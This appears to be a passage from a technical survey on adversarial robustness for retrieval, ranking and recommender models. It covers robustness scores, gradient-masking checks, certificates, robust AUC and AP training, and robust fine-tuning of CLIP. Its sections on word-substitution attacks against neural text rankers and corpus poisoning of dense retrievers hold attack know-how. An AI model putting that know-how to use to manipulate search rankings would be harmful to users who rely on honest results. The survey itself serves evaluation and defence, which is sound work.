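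With one query and a perturbed candidate, the sum and the rank always agree on which perturbation is better, because only one distance changes. They can disagree when the attacker perturbs the query, because that changes all the distances. Suppose c is at distance 0.9 and three rivals are at 0.85, so c ranks fourth and the sum is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. A perturbation that leaves c at 0.9 but moves one rival to 0.6 and the other two to 0.95 raises c to second, yet doubles the sum to 0.3. An attacker who minimises the sum would reject this perturbation even though it improves c's rank.

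Undefended models have almost no resistance to these attacks. On the SOP product photographs, with a budget of 8/255, the candidate attack moved random items from the middle of the list to the top 0.1%. Items that started in the top 1% fell to the 99.3% mark, almost the bottom. Raising one item for several queries is harder, because an item cannot be close to two queries that are far apart. On MNIST, the attack reached the top 3.3% for one query but only the top 15.9% on average for ten.

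### The Empirical Robustness Score

Because a defender does not know which of these attacks to expect, Zhou and colleagues designed the Empirical Robustness Score (ERS) to cover a range of them. All the attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model's weights, and use 32 steps of PGD. The ERS is the unweighted average of ten results, each rescaled so that 100 is best.

The table applies this to two models that Zhou and Patel trained on the CUB bird images with hardness manipulation. The working model used the hardness of Semihard triplets as its target, while the other used a fixed target of zero and collapsed. An item's rank percentile is 0 at the top of the list and 100 at the bottom.

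| Attack | How ERS scores it | Working model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an item by changing it | Twice its final percentile | 21.8 | 39.6 |
| Lower an item by changing it | 100 minus its final percentile | 49.5 | 7.6 |
| Raise an item by changing the query | Twice its final percentile | 21.6 | 84.0 |
| Lower an item by changing the query | 100 minus its final percentile | 55.4 | 48.1 |
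| Move the query towards a random image | 100 × (1 − cosine similarity) | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Move the query's embedding as far as possible | 100 × (1 − half the distance moved) | 63.9 | 100.0 |
| The same attack | Recall@1 | 13.3 | 1.2 |
| Bring wrong images closer and push right ones away | Recall@1 | 11.2 | 1.2 |
| Move the query towards the nearest wrong image | Recall@1 | 25.8 | 1.0 |
| Push the top result down | Share of queries that keep it in the top four | 1.2 | 14.1 |
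| **ERS** | Average | **29.6** | **29.7** |
| No attack | Clean Recall@1, not part of ERS | 38.4 | 0.8 |

The collapsed model scores higher even though it retrieves no better than chance. With 100 equally common bird species in the test set, picking images at random would give a Recall@1 of about 1%.

Nearly two thirds of the model's points come from two rows. It scores 100 on one because its embeddings cannot move. It scores 84 on the other because an attacker who changes the query struggles to promote a chosen item, which stays near the middle of the list. Both scores describe the model accurately, but neither is useful to a user. The three Recall@1 rows do show the failure, but they make up only three tenths of the average.

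Averaging has another weakness even for models that work, because it gives weak attacks the same weight as strong ones. An attacker would choose the most effective attack. For example, moving the query towards the nearest wrong image left an undefended model on CUB with a Recall@1 of 14.1%, while the other two attacks on Recall@1 reduced it to zero.

### Does the Adversarial Resistance Score fix it?

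Tian and colleagues find two faults in ERS. One of its attacks uses cosine similarity, although the models are trained with Euclidean distance. ERS also measures only the result after an attack, so a final Recall@1 of 20% counts the same whether the model started at 25% or 60%.

Their replacement, the Adversarial Resistance Score (ARS), drops the cosine attack and the measurement of how far the embedding moves. For each of the eight remaining measurements, it calculates how much of the attacker's intended change failed to happen:

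$$100\%\times\Big(1-\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{\text{goal}-\text{before}}\Big)$$

For example, one attack lowered CA-TRIDE's Recall@1 on CUB from 34.9% to 21.6%. The attacker's goal was to reduce it to zero, so the score is 21.6/34.9, or 62%.

The first complaint is weaker than it looks. For embeddings of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so both measures put images in the same order. The problem with the cosine attack is that its score ignores how similar the embeddings were before the attack. CA-TRIDE's embeddings on CUB are close together, and the average distance between images of different classes is 0.287. That corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.96, which the attack raised only to 0.97. ERS still gives the model just 3 points out of 100 for this attack.

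Closely packed embeddings distort the distance measurement in the opposite direction. An attacker could move CA-TRIDE's embeddings by only 0.16, which scores 92 points. But 0.16 is more than half the average distance between classes, so it can do considerable damage, and Tian and colleagues are right to remove this measurement.

ARS doesn't solve the problem of collapse, however, and probably makes it worse. The collapsed model has a Recall@1 of 0.8% before attack and 1.0% to 1.2% under attack. Because its recall doesn't fall, it gets the maximum score on all three Recall@1 attacks. With starting percentiles of 50 for the raising attacks and 0 for the lowering ones, and each score capped at 100, its ARS would be about 62, compared with 51.6 for CA-TRIDE, the best working model on CUB. ARS also leaves out the one attack on which the collapsed model scored zero.

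Dividing by clean accuracy favours weak models more generally. A model that falls from 60% to 30% scores 50, and one that falls from 20% to 12% scores 60, although the first still retrieves correct results for far more queries. ARS is useful for comparing models with similar clean accuracy. ARS and ERS rank ACT, hardness manipulation and CA-TRIDE in the same order on all three image collections, with CA-TRIDE first. For other comparisons, reporting clean and attacked Recall@1 side by side is more useful than either score.

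### Has the model resisted, or has the attack failed?

Every number in these scores depends on how well PGD optimized the attack objective. Zhou and Patel argue that adversarial training does not cause gradient masking, so an attacker without access to the weights should do no better than the white-box attacks. The premise is not always true, since the network that Mądry and colleagues trained against a single-step attack failed completely under PGD. The models in the ERS comparisons were trained against multi-step attacks, which makes this failure less likely, but they still need to be tested for it.

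One test that takes little compute is to compare attacks that have the same goal. Three of the ERS attacks try to lower Recall@1 by changing the query within the same budget, so their results would agree if all three came close to the true worst case. For hardness manipulation with the intra-class term, the results nearly agree on SOP. On CUB, however, Recall@1 ranged from 13.2% to 26.3% across the three attacks, so at least one was far from the worst case. The true worst case on CUB is at most 13.2%, and it could be lower because different attacks may succeed on different queries. A stricter test counts a query as robust only if every attack fails on it.

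More steps and more starting points also help. Zhou and colleagues start their candidate attack from the clean image, so repeating it gives the same result. Random starts could lead PGD to other peaks, as they can for squared error. The attack that aims at the nearest wrong image has a similar limitation, because it chooses its target before the first step. Repeating it for each of the ten nearest wrong images and keeping any success would be more thorough. The evaluator can stop adding steps and starts when the results no longer change. The evaluator has to judge success by the actual ranking, because the sum that PGD minimises can get worse while the rank improves.

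Another test is to increase the budget. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a competent attack never becomes less effective. The discreet query attack fails this test. On the Cars images, it pushed a top-ranked item of an undefended model down to the 10.0% mark with a budget of 2/255, but only to 3.8% with 8/255. Zhou and colleagues explain that larger changes trigger the penalty for disturbing the other results, which then dominates the loss. The smaller perturbation was still available, so the weaker result reflects a failure of the optimiser.

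The attack budget should be increased until accuracy is close to zero. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the query with a picture of something else, and no model can then find the right match. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack isn't working properly. Zhou and colleagues raised the budget in small steps on Fashion-MNIST, and the attacks grew stronger as expected. But they stopped at 77/255, the budget used in training. At that budget, the candidate attack on the ACT model had raised items only from the middle of the list to about the 35% mark, so the sweep ended too early to rule out gradient masking.

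Gradient-free attacks test for masking directly. They try many perturbations, observe the resulting rankings and keep the changes that help. This is normally much less efficient than following a gradient, so if such an attack does better than PGD, the gradients were misleading. ERS leaves these attacks out because a model that resists the easier white-box attacks should resist them too. That reasoning assumes the gradients are informative, which is what gradient-free attacks are meant to test.

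Finally, an evaluator has to adapt the attack to the defence. The sign function in a hashing model and the vote in an ensemble both block gradients, so the attack has to bypass them or replace them with smooth functions. Choosing the target well can also make the attack much stronger, as it did against hashing models.

### Why AutoAttack does not fit

For classifiers, AutoAttack makes many of these choices automatically. All four of its attacks need class scores. Two are PGD attacks, one that increases cross-entropy and one that increases a ratio of score differences. The third looks for the nearest boundary between classes, and the fourth is a random search that uses the scores but not gradients. A retrieval model outputs an embedding, which contains no class scores.

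For query attacks on Recall@1, an evaluator could construct them. The score of class k would be minus the distance from the query to the nearest stored image of that class:

$$z_k(q)=-\min_{x\in X_k} d(q,x)$$

where $X_k$ contains the stored images of class k. The correct class has the highest score exactly when Recall@1 counts the query as a success, so AutoAttack could run on these scores. The gradient for each class would come from a single image, and it would jump whenever a different image became the nearest.

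This construction does not help with candidate attacks, or with an attacker who wants to promote a particular item regardless of its class. For regression, the evaluator would first have to decide how large an error counts as a failure.

### Guarantees for the nearest match

However thorough the attacks are, a better one may exist. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation within a certain radius can change the result. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) provides one for the top match. It guarantees that, if the stored images are unaltered, the nearest one will still belong to the correct class after any change to the query with a Euclidean length below the radius. The nearest image itself and the rest of the list may change.

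The method replaces an embedding model f with an average over noisy copies of the image:

$$\bar f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+z)\big]$$

where z is random noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Two similar images have largely the same noisy copies, so their averages cannot be far apart, whatever the original network does. Write g for the gap between the distance to the nearest wrong image and the distance to the nearest correct one. The result is safe as long as the query's embedding moves by less than g/2. For a network whose embeddings have length 1, Wu and colleagues prove that this holds within the radius

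$$r=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac12+\frac g8\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and a gap of 0.4, the radius is 0.06. The gap can never exceed 2, so the radius can never exceed 1.35σ.

These radii are small for photographs. Wu and colleagues use images with 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, or 150,528 values. Changing every value by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, gives a perturbation of length 12.2. Even changing every value by 1/255 gives a length of 1.52, which is more than the largest possible radius at σ = 1, the strongest noise they tested. The certificate therefore guarantees nothing against the attacks in ERS at their usual budget. It gives much better protection against an attacker who changes only a few pixels slightly.

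More noise increases the radius but lowers Recall@1, because the network has to recognise products in noisier images. Training the original network on noisy images improved the results at every noise level.

Computing the average exactly is impossible, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which takes about three minutes on one graphics processor. Processing a collection of 5,000 stored images the same way would take more than ten days on that processor, but this is needed only once. To allow for sampling error, the method subtracts about 0.07 from the measured gap, so that the certificate holds with 99% probability. If the remainder is negative, the method certifies nothing. This happened for about 4% of the correctly matched queries on SOP, and for 14% with 10,000 copies.

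### Exact radii for linear metrics

The calculation is far cheaper when the embedding is linear. A Mahalanobis distance multiplies the inputs by a learned matrix and then measures ordinary Euclidean distance. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning*, derive the smallest change to an input x that makes a negative n as close as the positive p:

$$r=\frac{d_M(x,n)^2-d_M(x,p)^2}{2\,\|M(n-p)\|_2}$$

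Here $d_M$ is the learned distance, defined by the matrix M through $d_M(x,y)^2=(x-y)^{\top}M(x-y)$. Computing the radius requires no sampling or attack. If the radius is at least r for one positive against every negative, no change smaller than r can make a negative the nearest item.

The formula also shows why a large margin between distances does not guarantee robustness. Take x = (0, 0), p = (1, 0) and n = (1, 0.2). With Euclidean distance, the squared distances are 1 and 1.04, and the radius is 0.04/0.4 = 0.1. With a metric that stretches the second coordinate by a factor of ten, the squared distance to n is 5, so the difference between the squared distances grows from 0.04 to 4. The radius is still 0.1, because the metric magnifies the effect of the attacker's perturbation just as much, raising the denominator from 0.4 to 40.

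Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Provably Robust Metric Learning* that existing metric learning methods can produce metrics that are less robust than plain Euclidean distance. Their method learns a Mahalanobis distance with certified robustness, and its clean error was no higher than with earlier metric learning methods. Yang and colleagues instead add a penalty for small radii to an existing triplet loss. Their method classified more accurately than earlier robust methods across 16 datasets.

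Neither approach extends directly to deep networks. With a linear metric, the points equally far from p and n form a flat surface in the input space, so the distance to it has a simple formula. With a deep network, that surface is curved, and finding the nearest point on it is as hard as finding the best attack.

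## How do you train for the quality of a whole ranked list?

Recall@1 and the certificates for it cover only the first result. If a hospital ranks scans by the risk of a rare disease so that doctors read the most suspicious ones first, the order of the whole list matters. Classification accuracy is a poor measure of that order, because when one scan in a hundred shows the disease, a model that never reports it is right 99% of the time.

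### AUC and average precision

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random positive item has a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect order gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. Average precision (AP) puts more weight on the top of the list. At each positive item, it takes the share of items down to that point that are positive, and then averages these shares over the $n^+$ positives:

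$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{i\ \text{positive}}\frac{\text{rank of } i \text{ among the positives}}{\text{rank of } i \text{ among all items}}$$

Suppose that a model scores two positives and three negatives, and classifies an item as positive if its score is above 0.5:

| Change | Positives | Negatives | Accuracy | AUC | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47, 0.45 | 0.43, 0.41, 0.39 | 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
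| Last negative raised to 0.46 | 0.47, 0.45 | 0.46, 0.43, 0.41 | 60% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Last negative raised to 0.48 | 0.47, 0.45 | 0.48, 0.43, 0.41 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Raising one negative's score by 0.09 lowers AP from 1 to 0.58. Accuracy stays the same because all five scores remain below 0.5. AUC falls by the same amount each time the negative overtakes a positive, but AP falls more the second time because that positive was at the top of the list.

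*Maximization of Average Precision for Deep Learning with Adversarial Ranking Robustness* (Li, Tong and Yang, 2023) shows this also happening with a real model, trained with TRADES to find trucks in a small set of images. Perturbing one image lowered AP from 1.0 to 0.6 but left accuracy at 0.9. With few positives in the training data, TRADES had given nearly all images similar low scores, so small changes could reorder them.

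Neither measure is a sum over separate examples. AUC is an average over pairs, and its smooth version replaces each comparison with a loss ℓ on the difference between two scores:

$$\frac{1}{n^+n^-}\sum_{i\ \text{positive}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{negative}}\ell(s_i-s_j)$$

With 1,000 positives and 9,000 negatives there are nine million pairs, and the loss on one positive depends on 9,000 other images. AP does not split into a sum over pairs, because each of its terms is a ratio of two ranks. Ramzi, Thome and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust and Decomposable Average Precision for Image Retrieval* that this is also a problem for ordinary training, because the AP of small batches does not add up to the AP of the whole collection.

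### Replacing the pairs with averages

In *AdAUC*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022) remove the pairs by choosing the squared loss ℓ(t) = (1 − t)². Let a be the average score of the positives and b that of the negatives. The average over all pairs is then exactly

$$\mathrm{Var}(s^+)+\mathrm{Var}(s^-)+(1-a+b)^2$$

where the first two terms are the variances of the positive and negative scores. An image therefore interacts with the others only through a and b. The last square still mixes the two averages, and a third auxiliary number, α, separates them. Up to a constant and a scale factor, the loss becomes a minimum over a and b and a maximum over α of the average of

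$$g=\begin{cases}(1-p)\big[(s-a)^2-2(1+\alpha)s\big]-p(1-p)\alpha^2 & \text{for a positive}\\[2pt] p\big[(s-b)^2+2(1+\alpha)s\big]-p(1-p)\alpha^2 & \text{for a negative}\end{cases}$$

where p is the share of positives. At the optimum, a and b are the two averages and α = b − a. With these three numbers fixed, each image has its own loss and PGD can attack it alone.

But the attack changes the averages, so a and b should be updated after it. Hou and colleagues justify fixing them before the attack by subtracting γ‖x + δ‖² from the attacker's objective. If γ is large enough, the objective becomes concave in the perturbation, and a classical minimax theorem lets them swap the order. The extra term also rewards the attacker for shrinking pixel values, which is unrelated to AUC.

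The squared loss tracks the ranking only loosely. It reaches zero only when every positive outscores every negative by 1. In the five-item example, the perfect order has a loss of 0.90, and raising the negative's score to 0.48 increases the loss only to 0.96.

### How much the AUC loss helps

Hou and colleagues turned CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST into two-class datasets with about one positive for every nine negatives. They trained with ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. One version used the full attack throughout. The other stopped PGD early at first and let it get closer to a maximum as training went on. Each cell in the table gives clean AUC, followed by AUC under 20-step PGD.

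| Loss and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no attack | 0.73 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.01 | 0.97 / 0.00 |
| Cross-entropy, full attack | 0.67 / 0.23 | 0.62 / 0.27 | 0.95 / 0.86 |
| Cross-entropy, growing attack | 0.68 / 0.43 | 0.62 / 0.27 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| AUC loss, no attack | 0.79 / 0.01 | 0.65 / 0.12 | 0.99 / 0.39 |
| AUC loss, full attack | 0.73 / 0.42 | 0.63 / 0.30 | 0.98 / 0.94 |
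| AUC loss, growing attack | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.63 / 0.41 | 0.99 / 0.93 |

The AUC loss improved AUC on both clean and attacked data in every comparison that used the same kind of attack. On CIFAR-10, using the growing attack helped about as much as changing the loss.

Results under attack are still poor on the colour photographs. A model that gives every image the same score has an AUC of 0.5 if ties count as half, and no attack can lower it. Under attack, the best CIFAR-10 model barely beats this, and the best CIFAR-100 model falls below it.

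AutoAttack lowered AUC less than 20-step PGD did for 17 of the 18 models in the table, so relying on AutoAttack would have overstated their robustness. This is probably because AutoAttack is designed to change the predicted class and stops once it does, whereas AUC can keep falling as the score moves further.

### Does the attacker need the pairs?

Lowering a positive image's score can never raise AUC or AP, and neither can raising a negative's score. If the model scores each image on its own, the worst joint attack therefore lowers every positive's score and raises every negative's as far as the budget allows, one image at a time. Maximizing the squared loss moves the scores in the same directions as long as they lie between 0 and 1. PGD on two-class cross-entropy also moves each score in the right direction, so it can attack each image without using the others.

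Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Revisiting AUC-Oriented Adversarial Training With Loss-Agnostic Perturbations*, proving that, under mild conditions, AdAUC can use perturbations computed from an ordinary per-example loss. They also object that the original method assumes the attacker knows the developer trained for AUC.

Hou and colleagues motivate their method with a diagram in which an attack lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises AUC from 0.714 to 0.762. AUC can rise only if some positive moves from below a negative to above it, which cannot happen if the attack lowers every positive's score and raises every negative's. The advantage of an AUC loss must therefore come mainly from how training uses the attacked images. Training requires comparing positives with negatives because a change in the weights moves all the scores at once.

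### Keeping the clean order under attack

Li and colleagues make AP differentiable by replacing each comparison in the two ranks with a squared hinge. For a positive i and another item s, it is

$$\ell_{is}=\max\big(0,\ m-(h_i-h_s)\big)^2$$

where h is the score and the margin m is 0.6. The sum of these terms over the positives, divided by their sum over all items, stands in for i's term in AP. A ratio computed from one small batch is a biased estimate, so the method keeps running averages of the numerator and denominator for each positive.

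A second part of the loss protects the order. Li and colleagues turn the scores of the whole list into probabilities of being ranked first:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

They compute $q_i$ for the clean images and $q_i'$ for the attacked ones, then penalise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\sum_i q_i\log(q_i/q_i')$, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. If an attack raises every score by the same amount, the order does not change and the penalty is zero. TRADES would penalise that harmless shift because it compares each image's prediction with its own clean prediction.

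The attacker ignores this penalty and runs PGD on each image's own loss. Li and colleagues separate the two objectives because a real attacker usually changes one image and doesn't control the rest of the list. By the previous argument, such an attack is also effective against the full ranking.

They tested the method on one-against-the-rest tasks from CIFAR-10 and on rare conditions in driving photographs, such as tunnels. The table shows AP on clean images, then AP under a ten-step PGD attack with an adaptive step size and a budget of 8/255.

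| Training | CIFAR-10, average | Tunnels |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no attack | 0.894 / 0.052 | 0.629 / 0.001 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.493 / 0.267 | 0.409 / 0.224 |
| TRADES | 0.563 / 0.284 | 0.446 / 0.182 |
| AP loss with list penalty | 0.635 / 0.259 | 0.573 / 0.288 |
| AP loss with list and image penalties | 0.653 / 0.325 | 0.556 / 0.296 |

AP cannot fall to zero, because the positives have to appear somewhere in the list. When one item in ten is positive, a random order gives an AP of about 0.1, and putting all the positives last gives about 0.052. The attack on the undefended CIFAR-10 model therefore produced almost the worst possible ranking.

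The version with both penalties beat TRADES on clean and attacked images in both tasks. The results for the list penalty alone are less convincing. On CIFAR-10, its attacked AP was 0.295 under fixed-step PGD, slightly above TRADES, and 0.259 under the stronger attack. Combining the AP loss with only a TRADES-style penalty on each image gave 0.311 under fixed-step PGD. On tunnels, the list penalty alone did better than the image penalty, but the two versions also used different attacks.

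On CIFAR-10, using the AP loss directly in the min-max objective gave a clean AP of 0.471 and an attacked AP of 0.276, about the same as standard adversarial training with cross-entropy. The improvement comes from training on clean AP and adding penalties for robustness. Part of it may also come from handling the rare class better. Li and colleagues mention an adversarial training method that gives rare classes more weight, but do not compare against it.

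### Text search: changing words

A search engine often retrieves a hundred candidate passages with a quick method and then orders them with a neural ranker. The ranker takes the query and a passage as input and outputs a relevance score. A website owner can reword a passage to try to improve its position.

Pixel attacks do not carry over directly to text. The model turns each word into an embedding, and gradients can be computed only for these embeddings. A small step along the gradient usually produces an embedding that matches no word. The attacker therefore has to search through actual word substitutions, within a budget that limits how many words may change.

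In *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train against an attack that replaces up to 20 words with synonyms to raise a passage's score. Their loss weights two parts equally. The first is cross-entropy for picking the relevant passage out of a group. The second compares the order of the candidates before and after the attack, and needs no relevance labels.

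One version of the comparison uses the same KL penalty as Li and colleagues. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is too mild when a single passage jumps from the bottom to the top and the others each move down by one place. Their alternatives use the probability of the complete order. The simpler one, based on a ranking loss called ListMLE, is

$$-\sum_{j}\log\frac{e^{f_j'}}{\sum_{k\ge j}e^{f_k'}}$$

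where $f_j'$ is the attacked score of the passage that ranked in place j before the attack. This is cross-entropy for choosing the first passage from the whole list, the second from those that remain, and so on. The other alternative, based on ListNet, compares the probabilities of that order under the clean and attacked scores.

The experiments used MS MARCO, a collection of 8.84 million web passages. For each of 1,000 queries, the attack changed nine passages ranked 11 to 100. The table gives results for BERT, a pretrained language model. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if that passage is outside the top ten. The last column shows how many attacked passages rose in the ranking at all.

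| Training | Clean MRR | Attacked MRR | Passages that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92% |
| Random synonyms | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63% |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55% |
| Order penalty, KL | 0.386 | 0.369 | 41% |
| Order penalty, ListNet | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36% |
| Order penalty, ListMLE | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38% |

Unlike most image defences, the order penalties slightly improved clean results. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the extra learning from unlabelled passages. It may also help that a synonym seldom changes whether a passage answers a question, so a ranker loses little by ignoring the difference. Training and testing used the same attack, so it is unclear how the model would handle other kinds of rewriting.

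Newer attacks generate whole passages. *Led to Mislead* (2026) trains a language model to write text that raises a document's rank. Its attacks transfer to rankers that read query and document together, to embedding models and to rankers built on large language models. A defence trained only on synonym substitutions may offer little protection against these attacks.

Attackers can also target dense retrievers, which embed queries and documents separately, by adding documents to the collection. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) generates documents whose words differ from a real document's but whose embeddings stay close to that document's embedding. The attack is fast enough to supply training data, and in preliminary tests adversarial training made it less successful without harming retrieval. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness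 in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that adversarial training significantly improved robustness at every model and data size tested. It also made robustness change predictably with size, whereas the robustness of ordinary models fluctuated too much to fit a clear trend.

Certificates exist for text rankers too, but their coverage is limited. *RobustMask* (2025), which randomly hides words, certifies just over 20% of the top ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their content.

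### Recommendation: robustness or regularisation?

A recommender often represents each user u and each item i by learned vectors $p_u$ and $q_i$ and ranks items by the product $p_u\cdot q_i$. Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), a standard loss for this task, compares an item i that the user has chosen with an item j that the user has not:

$$L_{\text{BPR}}=-\log\sigma\big(p_u\cdot q_i-p_u\cdot q_j\big)$$

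where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The inputs are identity numbers, and changing user 17 to user 18 means asking about someone else. He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, therefore perturb the learned vectors. Writing Θ for all the vectors, their method, APR, minimises

$$L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta+\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{BPR}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{BPR}}\|}$$

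with a limit of ε on the change to each vector. The attack takes one step, which moves the user's vector towards the unchosen item and away from the chosen one.

Xiangnan He and colleagues first trained with BPR until it had almost stopped improving, then switched to APR. They measured how often an item held back from training appeared in a user's top 100. Without an attack, this rose from 17.2% to 18.9% on Yelp businesses, from 34.0% to 36.0% on Pinterest images and from 50.7% to 57.6% on Gowalla places.

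APR seems to act as a regulariser. Its gains were larger for vectors with more dimensions, which overfit more easily, and APR with 32 dimensions did better than BPR with 64. Unlike an ordinary penalty on large weights, APR increased the vectors' norms. Its objective is closer to sharpness-aware minimisation, a regularisation method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

The evidence for robustness is harder to interpret. On Gowalla, a one-step attack with ε = 0.5 lowered the ranking score of the BPR-trained model by 26.3% and that of the APR-trained model by only 2.9%. But longer vectors alone can make a model look more robust. Doubling every vector quadruples the gaps between scores and only about doubles the effect of a small fixed perturbation, while the recommendations stay the same. He et al. acknowledge that longer vectors reduce the impact of perturbations and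 point out that scaling alone could not have improved accuracy. However, scaling could account for part of the robustness.

In *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) tested APR with stronger attacks on music data from LastFM. A one-step attack lowered its ranking score by 11%, and multi-step attacks lowered it by about 58% on average. The same attacks lowered the score of the model trained only with BPR by 40% and 95%, so APR still helped.

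The multi-step attacks could move farther than the one-step attack, though. The one-step attack moves a total distance of ε. Each step of the multi-step attacks covers ε/4, and the limit of ε applies only to each separate entry, so 25 steps can cover more than six times the distance. Anelli and colleagues found that 25 steps with a fifth of the ε matched the one-step attack, and at that setting the two can move almost equally far. Much of the extra damage may therefore come from the longer distance.

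People outside the company normally can't edit these vectors, and Anelli and colleagues present the attacks as a test of sensitivity, for example to updates when new users join. Someone who wants to manipulate a recommender is more likely to create fake user profiles, which change the training data. He and colleagues did not test APR against fake profiles.

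## How much clean accuracy can a pretrained encoder keep?

APR, the recommender method, adds its attack only after ordinary training has almost stopped improving the model. The same order suits large image encoders, because repeating their original training would cost far too much. The triplet defences lowered the clean Recall@1 of their small networks by 15 to 17 points on birds and products. Fine-tuning a large encoder for robustness can do wider damage, because the encoder already works on many kinds of images and training it on one kind can make it worse on all the others.

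CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images so that each image's embedding lies close to its caption's. To classify an image without further training, the user describes each class in a phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's.

Like other undefended models, CLIP is not robust to adversarial attacks. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked it with a budget of 2/255. Its accuracy fell to zero on ImageNet and averaged zero on 13 other datasets.

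### Class names or original embeddings

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies standard adversarial training to CLIP's own way of classifying. Write φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and $t_k$ for the sentence that names class k. The loss on an image x with label y is

$$-\log\frac{e^{c_y}}{\sum_k e^{c_k}},\qquad c_k=\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

This is cross-entropy with cosine similarities as the class scores. Training updates only the image encoder, and the text encoder stays fixed.

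FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy $\phi_0$ of the original encoder and minimises

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

FARE's only loss is the embedding-distance penalty. The attack perturbs the image to move its embedding as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, and training reduces that distance. As in TRADES, the attack needs a random start. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten PGD steps and two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

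### Why FARE's encoder fits back into a larger system

Many systems include CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, passes the encoder's output through a connecting layer to a language model. Its developers trained that layer on the original embeddings, so a replacement encoder works only if its embeddings are similar to the originals.

TeCoA's loss does not ensure this. It compares images only with the sentences for ImageNet's classes, so an image's embedding can drift relative to other texts without increasing the loss. The loss also depends only on cosine similarities, which do not change with an embedding's length, but LLaVA uses the embedding without normalizing it. Retraining the connecting layer could correct the lengths but not the drift.

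FARE's loss limits how far both clean and adversarial embeddings can move from the original encoder's clean embedding. The loss on an image is the largest squared distance the attacker can cause, and the attacker may choose δ = 0, which leaves the image clean. If the loss is L, the clean embedding and every adversarial one therefore lie within √L of the original. When L is small, LLaVA receives nearly the same input as it would from the original encoder on the clean image, with or without an attack.

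The same distance also limits how much classification can change. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that moving an embedding by $s$ changes its cosine similarity to any text by at most $2s/\|\phi_0(x)\|$. If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1, so a class that led all others by more than 0.2 is still predicted. This protection holds only for images with a small loss, and training makes the loss small only for images like those in ImageNet.

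### Clean and robust results

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for a large version of CLIP. The attacks were the first two in AutoAttack.

| Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 others, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, budget 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, budget 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
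| TeCoA, budget 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, budget 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA beats FARE in every comparison on ImageNet because it was trained on its labels. With a perturbation budget of 2/255 in training, TeCoA's clean accuracy on ImageNet was higher than the original model's. On the other datasets, FARE kept about seven more points of clean accuracy than TeCoA at both training budgets.

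FARE's narrow lead in the last column comes from one dataset, PCAM, which contains images of tissue with or without tumours. FARE's model scored 50% on it with and without an attack, no better than guessing. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31% at 4/255, so FARE's advantage at this budget is in clean accuracy.

Even FARE's clean accuracy depends on the kind of image. With the larger training budget, it rose from 83.3% to 84.7% on Caltech's pictures of everyday objects but fell from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT's satellite images. Keeping the embeddings of ImageNet photographs in place evidently did little to preserve accuracy on the satellite images.

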